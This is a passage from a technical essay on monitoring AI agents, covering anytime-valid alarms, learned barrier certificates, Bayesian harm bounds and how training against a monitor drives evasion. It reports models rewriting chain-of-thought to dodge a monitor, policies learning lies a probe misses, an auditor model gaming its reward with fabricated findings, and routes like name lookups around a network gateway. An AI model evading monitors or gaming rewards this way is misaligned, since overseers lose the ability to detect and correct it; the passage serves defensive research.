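If $\lambda$ stays between 0 and $\Lambda$, summing the updates shows that the average loss over $T$ rounds is at most $\alpha + \Lambda/(\eta T)$. The bound holds even if the agent changes or an attacker chooses the cases. But the system becomes more cautious only after observing a loss, so the method suits frequent, minor harms better than an irreversible leak.

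### Repeated checks and e-processes

A company that monitors an agent for months will check the evidence many times, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the company uses an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate to check whether the rate of unsafe runs has exceeded a limit. If it repeats the test at ten evenly spaced points as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and that chance approaches 100% if the company keeps testing indefinitely.

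Dividing the error budget among a fixed number of tests solves the problem. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, do this for a monitor that tracks the KL divergence of an agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes from a reference. With two such channels, a false alarm rate of 0.5% for each keeps the total at or below 1%. They have not yet tested their system empirically. But dividing a budget among thousands of checks over time would leave each with very little power to detect anything.

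An e-process avoids this division. It is a running measure of evidence $M_t \ge 0$ against a null hypothesis $H_0$, such as "the unsafe rate is at most 1%", with the property that

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_0}[M_\tau] \le 1$$

for every rule $\tau$ that decides when to stop by looking only at the data so far. One can think of $M_t$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy for when to quit makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality follows:

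$$\Pr_{H_0}\!\left(\sup_{t} M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits when their wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$. If the probability of this were above $\alpha$, the gambler's average wealth on quitting would exceed $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$, which contradicts the property above. The company can therefore check $M_t$ after every run, indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

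For the file-sending agent, the null hypothesis is that at most 1% of runs are unsafe, and the bet is on an unsafe rate of 5%. Each unsafe run multiplies the evidence by $0.05/0.01 = 5$, and each safe run multiplies it by $0.95/0.99$, or about 0.96. At an unsafe rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.96 = 1$, so the bet is fair. Raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 100 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

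| Runs so far | Evidence | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unsafe runs in a row at the start | 125 | yes |
| 5 unsafe runs, spread over 100 | 62 | no |
| 6 unsafe runs, spread over 100 | 324 | yes |
| 100 safe runs, then 3 unsafe | 2 | no |

If the true rate is 5%, the alarm takes somewhat more than 110 runs on average. But at a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, the evidence tends to shrink and the alarm may never come, because this bet breaks even at 2.5%. The company can instead average several e-processes that bet on different rates, since the average is also an e-process. A long safe period also uses up the gambler's wealth, so an agent that deteriorates later takes longer to trigger the alarm, as the last row of the table shows. All of this requires someone to decide correctly, after each run, whether it was unsafe.

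Sadhuka and colleagues apply the idea within a single run. A model called a verifier scores each of the agent's steps. The evidence is the probability of that sequence of scores among failed runs divided by its probability among successful ones. If they knew this ratio exactly, Ville's inequality would give the threshold without any calibration. But they have to learn the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs, so they set the threshold by applying their stricter conformal rule to the highest evidence value from each successful calibration run.

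Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of the failed runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. Stopping a run whenever the verifier's own score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failed runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones. The conformal threshold on the verifier's raw scores stopped 12% of the successful runs, which is within the limit, but caught only 36% of the failed ones. These failures were wrong answers, and they leave detecting harmful runs to later work. A company could hardly accept interrupting 31% of its successful runs, so the results at strict limits matter more for safety than this comparison.

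### Watching a learned barrier certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use an e-process to test a safety proof while the system runs. They study systems with random disturbances, for which a barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state with three properties:

$$B(x) \ge 0, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \text{ outside the safe set}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le B(x_t).$$

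Low values are safe here, whereas the barrier functions for the braking car were high in safe states. If all three properties hold, a system that starts at $x_0$ stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - B(x_0)$. A neural network can be built to satisfy the first two properties. The third depends on how the real system moves, so a certificate learned in simulation may fail when deployed.

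The null hypothesis is that the third property holds. After each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,\big(B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)\big)$$

where the size of the bet $\lambda_t \ge 0$ depends only on earlier steps. If $B$ keeps rising, the evidence grows. The monitor stops betting when $B$ has recently been falling, so a long quiet period doesn't exhaust its wealth. It needs no model of the system and no calibration runs.

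Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. They permitted a false alarm rate of 5% and set the alarm threshold at 20. They had valid certificates for two systems and proved that the certificates for two others were wrong.

| System | Certificate | Starting states with alarms in over 5% of runs | Highest alarm rate from any starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
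| One-dimensional system | valid | 0% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% |
| The same oscillator, with a disturbance from step 100 | invalid | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Oscillator with a neural controller | invalid | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The certificate for the neural controller was wrong from the start, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold. When the runs lasted only 100 steps, the monitor raised no alarms.

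Users can change the threshold during a run. A threshold that starts high and falls to 20 prevents early false alarms and keeps the 5% guarantee, but it delays detection. Even with this delay, stopping the neural controller at the alarm reduced the share of runs that became unsafe from 42.9% to 22.7%. A threshold that starts low gives earlier alarms but a weaker guarantee.

Cao and colleagues chose the low start for a robot arm controlled by a pretrained network. They injected faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and locked the arm's joints at the alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty attempts without this stop, and in 19 with it. The nominal false alarm rate was 10%, but the low start raises the proved limit to about 27%. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, the arm left the workspace in 40 attempts. In some of the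 remaining failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence built up.

An alarm is evidence against the certificate but does not predict an accident. The disturbed oscillator triggered alarms in 47% of runs, although it never left the safe set. A run without an alarm is even harder to interpret, because the certificate may be valid, the run may have been too short, or the system may never have visited the states where the certificate fails. A valid certificate may also guarantee very little. For example, the constant function $B = 1$ has all three properties and would never cause an alarm, but it guarantees only that the probability of staying safe is at least zero.

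The guarantee also applies to each run separately. At 5% per run, a fleet that completes 1,000 runs could have 50 false alarms. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in all 1,000 runs to 5% would require raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000, which would slow detection.

### Rare harms and clean records

The robot arm also made 30 attempts without any fault, and none of them triggered an alarm. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit:

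$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30 attempts without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. To show that the file-sending agent leaks in at most one run in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a leak, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 runs a day. If one leak occurs, it would need about 4.7 million runs in total.

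The rule assumes that the runs are independent, resemble future use and come from one unchanged policy. Three million runs on the same thousand prompts would provide little evidence about other prompts, and the company must restart the count whenever it updates the agent. It must also be able to recognise a leak. If its checks find only half of all leaks, three million runs with no detected leak give a limit of two in a million.

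A cap on the probability ratio for a whole run limits how much more common leaks can become under a new policy, so developers can apply some of this evidence to that policy. If a gateway can block an event outright, the company doesn't need to estimate the event's probability, but it still has to test the gateway.

### Base rates and stages of review

The rarity of harmful sessions also affects what share of alarms are genuine. Suppose the company's agents complete a million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. A probe flags 1% of harmless sessions and 95% of harmful ones. A reviewing model then examines only the flagged sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones. The table gives the expected numbers.

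| | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the probe | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the reviewing model as well | 100 | 8.6 | 8% |

The probe alone would give the company's staff about a thousand false alarms for every genuine one. After the review, they would have about 109 sessions to read, of which 8 or 9 are harmful. That workload is manageable, but the staff would need to stay alert even though more than nine in ten alarms are false.

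The calculation requires the reviewing model's error rates on sessions that the probe has already flagged. Developers often measure both detectors on ordinary sessions and multiply the rates, which is correct only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If both react to confidential documents, for example, the reviewing model might flag 30% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, and the staff would have 3,000 false alarms to read.

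Correlation affects detection much less than it affects false alarms here. If the reviewing model catches 90% of all harmful sessions, the two stages together catch between 85% and 90%, however their errors are related. If each detector flags 1% of all harmless sessions, the number of false alarms could be anything from zero to 10,000. If either detector could raise an alarm by itself, shared misses would matter most.

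### A Bayesian bound on harm

All these methods learn error rates from past runs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding the probability of harm for each action before the agent takes it, including actions it has never tried. The monitor considers many theories of how the world works, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$, which observations $D$ update to a posterior $P(\tau \mid D)$. The monitor uses the highest prediction from any theory that is still plausible, because the true theory may be in the minority and averaging the predictions would then be risky.

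To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set $\mathcal{C}_\alpha$ if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $x$ the action and its context. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, D, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{C}_\alpha} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, D, \tau)$$

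at every time and for every action. The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent may change its behaviour as it learns.

The proof uses the same tool as the alarms above. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, the ratio $P(\tau^*)/P(\tau^* \mid D)$ starts at 1 and does not rise on average, so it is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If the ratio never reaches $1/\delta$, the posterior of $\tau^*$ stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, and therefore above $\alpha$, so $\tau^*$ is always in the plausible set.

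Suppose four theories remain about an email address that the file-sending agent wants to use.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction is 3.5%, so a guardrail that applies a 5% limit to the average would allow the email. With $\alpha = 0.05$, theories A, B and C are plausible and the bound is 20%, so a guardrail that applies the limit to the bound would block it. But for $\delta = 10\%$, that value of $\alpha$ is valid only if the true theory had a prior probability above one half. If its prior was 1% and the company wants $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. Theory D then counts as plausible and the bound rises to 90%. A monitor that uses many theories, each with a small prior, will therefore block many actions.

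A simpler version applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. Once there are enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm gives a valid bound. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

Both versions assume that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. If data can leave only through the send tool in every theory on the list, the monitor will assign zero probability to leaks through name lookups, whatever the evidence. The posterior may then concentrate on the theory that best predicts ordinary events, which could still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

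A related problem is that the system's records of harm can become inaccurate. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records show harm. Data cannot distinguish the two while the records are accurate, and once the recording fails, the second theory fits the data better even though it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as a harm in its own right. While the records are accurate and $\alpha$ is small enough, the true theory stays in the plausible set, so the monitor can try to block the first attempt at tampering.

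The bound was tested in a simulated game with 10 actions and up to 25 steps, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, so the experiment shows no clear practical gain from the more complicated rule.

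A limit on the risk of each action may still allow a high risk over a whole run. In the game, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If every action carried a 10% risk, an agent would have a 93% chance of causing an explosion within 25 steps.

Later in 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed a cautious imitator of human behaviour that uses the same pessimism. Neither method is practical yet for a large agent, because nobody can compute the necessary posteriors exactly. A neural network could estimate them, but the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and ask how developers could ensure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

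## What happens when training depends on the measurement

A monitor's error rate is measured on particular policies. If training then favours behaviour that a fixed monitor fails to flag, the policy changes and the measured error rate may no longer hold. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

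A measurement can influence training in three ways.

| Where it enters | Example for the file-sending agent |
|---|---|
| The reward or loss | Every run that a leak probe flags loses reward. |
| The selection of samples or checkpoints | The developers train several versions and keep the one with the fewest flags, or fine-tune only on unflagged runs, as in the Gradient Fingerprint experiment. |
| The developers' own decisions | Too many flags stop the run, and the developers change the data or the reward and start again until the count is acceptable. |

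A monitor is under the most optimization pressure when its output is part of the reward, because the training algorithm adjusts the policy after every batch. Using the monitor for selection applies less pressure, since selection can only choose among agents or samples that training has already produced. Developers who change the training setup in response to the monitor make far fewer changes than the algorithm does, but they think about each one.

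### A monitor in the reward

Suppose the file-sending agent behaves well in 90% of runs, leaks and is flagged by the probe in 9.9%, and leaks unflagged in 0.1%, so the probe catches 99% of leaks. The task reward mistakenly favors leaking, so an unflagged leak gets a reward of 2 and a well-behaved run gets 1, while a flagged leak gets −1. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each kind of run by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the run's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

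| KL penalty $\beta$ | Runs flagged | Runs with a leak | Share of leaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 10% | 99% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.0004% | 14% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | almost none | 96% | almost none |

Some training against the probe reduces leaks from 10% to about 1%. With a weaker penalty, unflagged leaks, which were rare, become the main kind. Developers who saw only the first column of results would think the agent improved with each row of the table.

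Baker and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2025 with a monitor that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. When they penalised reasoning that showed a plan to hack the reward, the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, according to a summary in Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). The monitor had been useful when it was used only to observe the model, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, cites the same study as evidence that reading the chain of thought helps to detect reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

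A score can also fail as a reward when the model can increase it by raising alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to audit other models for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and then for its results on models with a planted behaviour. It gamed both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by claiming conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model gave a more robust reward. The training also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

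### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave tested the use of a lie detector that reads activations in training. Their dataset contains 65,000 invented conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's instructions include a record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies any incident.

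1. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the middle layer's activations at the last token of each answer.
2. They simulated labellers who prefer a lie unless the probe flags it. The scores were 1 for the truth, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected lie, the same values as in the leak example.
3. They trained language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on these labels with two methods. GRPO reinforces those of the current policy's own answers that score best under a reward model fitted to the labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers and never samples from the policy.
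4. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. It agreed with human judges in 91% of cases.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% once the probe caught fewer than about 75% of them. A policy that samples many answers can find the kind of lie that the probe misses and get a reward close to 2 every time, compared with 1 for the truth. A random lie does much worse, averaging $0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 2 = -0.1$ with a probe that catches 70% of lies. DPO doesn't sample its own answers, and its models lied in less than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates.

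With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one produced about 90% undetected lies. The strong penalty worked because it kept the model close to the reference model, which had already learned to be honest.

Training produced honest models partly because the reward model was weak. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, the labels contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to favour them. When Cundy and Gleave substituted a stronger reward model with access to the true scores, deception generally increased. A detection rate that is high enough today may therefore be too low for a reward model that learns from fewer examples.

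Cundy and Gleave always ran the probe on the original model's activations, so a policy could evade it only by changing its wording. They did not test whether a network under pressure to evade the probe would change its own activations. The evasion they did find was incomplete, because many of the lies scored just under the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, with more false alarms.

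In an earlier study, which Cundy and Gleave cite, Papadatos and Freedman applied less optimization pressure to their probe and got a better result. They included a probe for flattery in the scores used to choose the best of several sampled answers, and flattery decreased.

### Retrying until a run passes

Suppose a training recipe always produces a bad agent, and a bad agent passes the monitor 5% of the time. If the developers retry up to 20 times and the results are independent, the probability that at least one bad run passes is

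$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

No agent was trained against the monitor or learned anything about it. To keep the probability of passing at least one bad run at 5% over 20 independent attempts, the monitor could pass only 0.26% of bad runs.

A pass is weaker evidence of a good run when the training recipe produces bad runs more often. Suppose good runs pass 95% of the time and bad runs pass 5% of the time. If half of all runs are bad, a run that passes has a 5% chance of being bad, whether it was the first attempt or the twentieth. If 99% of runs are bad, that chance is 84%. Failed attempts help distinguish the two recipes, because nineteen failures in a row would happen about 31% of the time with the second but only about twice in a million times with the first. A safety report that mentions only the run that passed omits this evidence.

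Real attempts are rarely independent. If all the runs share one flaw and the monitor either catches it every time or never does, the probability that at least one bad run passes stays at 5% however many times developers retry. That probability can grow when developers study each failure and adjust the training recipe. If each adjustment raises a bad run's chance of passing by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 24% on the twentieth, the probability that at least one of the twenty passes is 96%.

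According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking progress when the measured recognition is above a threshold. If developers change the training until the measurement falls below the threshold, the model may recognise fewer tests, or it may show its recognition less.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

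Developers can also accidentally make a monitor's evidence part of the reward. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores each run, and that score helps determine the reward. If the grader can see the chain of thought, training may favour reasoning that looks good to the grader. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models.

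Redwood Research, an outside group, assessed an early draft from OpenAI in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI found the accidental grading by building an automatic detector and searching past runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

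OpenAI concluded that accidentally showing the models' reasoning to graders during training was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Measured monitorability, or how well an observer can identify properties of a model's actions such as harm, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, and the properties under study didn't change.

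Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, the model might have mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, or 1.5 in every 100,000 of all runs, and the grader might have marked down only those. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so a comparison of graders could easily miss an effect of 1%. The monitorability measure could also stay constant, because the rest of the model's reasoning would be the same.

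Such a small effect could still matter because the training runs are large. Redwood's reviewer supposes a run of ten trillion tokens, in which a 1% effect on 1.5% of the trajectories would involve 1.5 billion tokens. He thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that models learned to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similar matters. If they did, a monitor would probably still detect a harmful action from the reasoning that led to it, but developers might have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals. He adds that the public evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

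Under the September guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the guidelines as early practices that the company expects to revise.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't isolate it from training. Redwood's reviewer points out that rewards for answers can also change the reasoning, and that new models often learn from the outputs of earlier ones and can inherit their faults. He considers it plausible that both matter more than the accident did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this concern. It found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought, while better pretraining and some architectural changes let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning.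 OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

### Keeping monitors out, or using some of them

One position is that no monitor should influence training. A monitor's measured error rate then stays meaningful for longer, and an auditor has a simple rule to check. The strongest evidence for this is the experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which the penalty removed the visible signs that had made the monitor useful.

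Some argue instead that developers should use some monitors in training and hold others back. If a monitor only observes, developers have to find another way to remove the misbehaviour it detects. Cundy and Gleave think developers will use lie detectors for labelling anyway to save money, because a detector reduces the number of expensive labels needed to train an honest model, as long as the model doesn't adapt to the detector. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods that don't sample from the policy, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

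Under OpenAI's guidelines, graders do not see the model's reasoning, but developers should adjust them to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. In August OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, but did not say whether the reward uses any output from its activation classifiers.

The case for using a monitor in training depends on the monitor's detection rate, which developers may not know. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the outcome changed from mostly lies to mostly truth as detection rose from about 70% to about 90%. A probe that catches 90% of staged lies might catch only 70% of the lies a model tells on its own, and developers would need other evidence to find out. Training with a monitor is therefore hard to defend without a separate monitor that was kept out of training and still works. For monitors of reasoning, keeping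 the monitor out of training looks safer, because a model can change how it describes a plan without changing the plan.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to improve reasoning without using a monitor at all. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output, in the sense of mutual information. For a single run, this quantity is

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt, reasoning})}{p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

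If an observer puts the probability that the file-sending agent will choose an outside address at 10% after reading only the prompt, and at 90% after also reading the reasoning, the value is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats. Bakker and Anwar applied their objective to three models with damaged monitorability, including one that had learned to avoid a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In undamaged models, the objective helped both probes and readers of the reasoning predict unsafe responses. Reasoning in a private code would satisfy the formula equally well, so developers still need to check that people and monitors can read the reasoning.

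### Showing that a held-back monitor is independent

A monitor is held back only if its results have not influenced any of the rewards, samples, checkpoints or decisions about the run. Developers can support this claim by logging each time someone ran the monitor, the result and what changed afterwards. The log should also include failed attempts. If a grader may have accidentally seen the reasoning, Redwood's reviewer suggests measuring the effect directly by taking the average difference between the scores of graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward.

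Each decision based on the held-back monitor makes it less independent. Suppose it also passes 5% of bad runs, and its errors are independent of the training monitor's. If the developers retry up to 20 times against the training monitor and then test the chosen run once with the held-back one, the probability that a bad run passes both is 3.2%. If they repeat the whole procedure after each failure, for up to ten attempts in total, the probability rises to 28%.

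A monitor held back from training can still fail if it resembles one that training used. Two probes trained on the same staged leaks may have the same blind spots, in which case a policy that evades one would evade both. To test for this, developers need harmful cases from the current policy, with labels from a source that neither monitor affects, such as network logs or marked files planted for the purpose. They can then measure what share of the leaks missed by the training monitor are also missed by the held-back monitor. Some overlap is normal because certain leaks are hard for any monitor to detect, so developers can compare this share with its value before training. If it rose from 10% to 60%, the held-back monitor has lost much of its value.

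This test needs enough harmful cases to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the held-back monitor misses 10 of 100 leaks, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. A well-trained agent may produce no leaks in ordinary runs, so developers may have only staged leaks to test on. A sharp fall in alarms from the training monitor but not from the held-back monitor is good evidence of evasion. If both fall, the agent may have improved or may have learned to evade both.

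Outside assessors could check such claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make, including that training gave no incentive to subvert the developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team will get checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions in training. An assessor would need those records to find out whether a supposedly separate monitor had influenced a run. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

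### Limits enforced outside the policy

The network allow-list doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Developers can penalise refused connections during training without weakening the gateway. The agent will try fewer forbidden connections, and the gateway will still refuse the rest.

Training can still make harm more likely by moving the agent towards situations the designers left out of their model. Refusals remove the reward for blocked routes, so any remaining reward comes from open ones, such as a name lookup that bypasses the gateway. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It isolates them with sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters around the whole cluster, and has its strongest models try to break out. This search can find a route the designers missed before training does, but a failed search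 doesn't prove that no route exists.

The braking car shows the same effect. Its barrier function is based on brakes that slow the car by 2 m/s², which is false on a wet road. Suppose 1% of trips are on wet roads, and on 1% of trips a cautious driver comes close enough to the barrier's limit to crash if the road is wet. If the two are independent, the driver crashes on one trip in 10,000. A policy trained for speed learns to use all the margin that the barrier allows, so it comes that close on every trip and crashes on one in 100. The barrier is unchanged and its proof still holds on dry roads, but the same error in the brake model now causes 100 times as many crashes.

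A barrier that is a trained network has both weaknesses. If developers train a policy to earn reward while a learned score determines which actions are allowed, the policy can come to favour actions that the network wrongly scores as safe. For example, the error rates that Ahmed and Begum measured for their robot arm apply only to the policy they tested, and would need to be measured again if that policy were trained further with the monitor in place.
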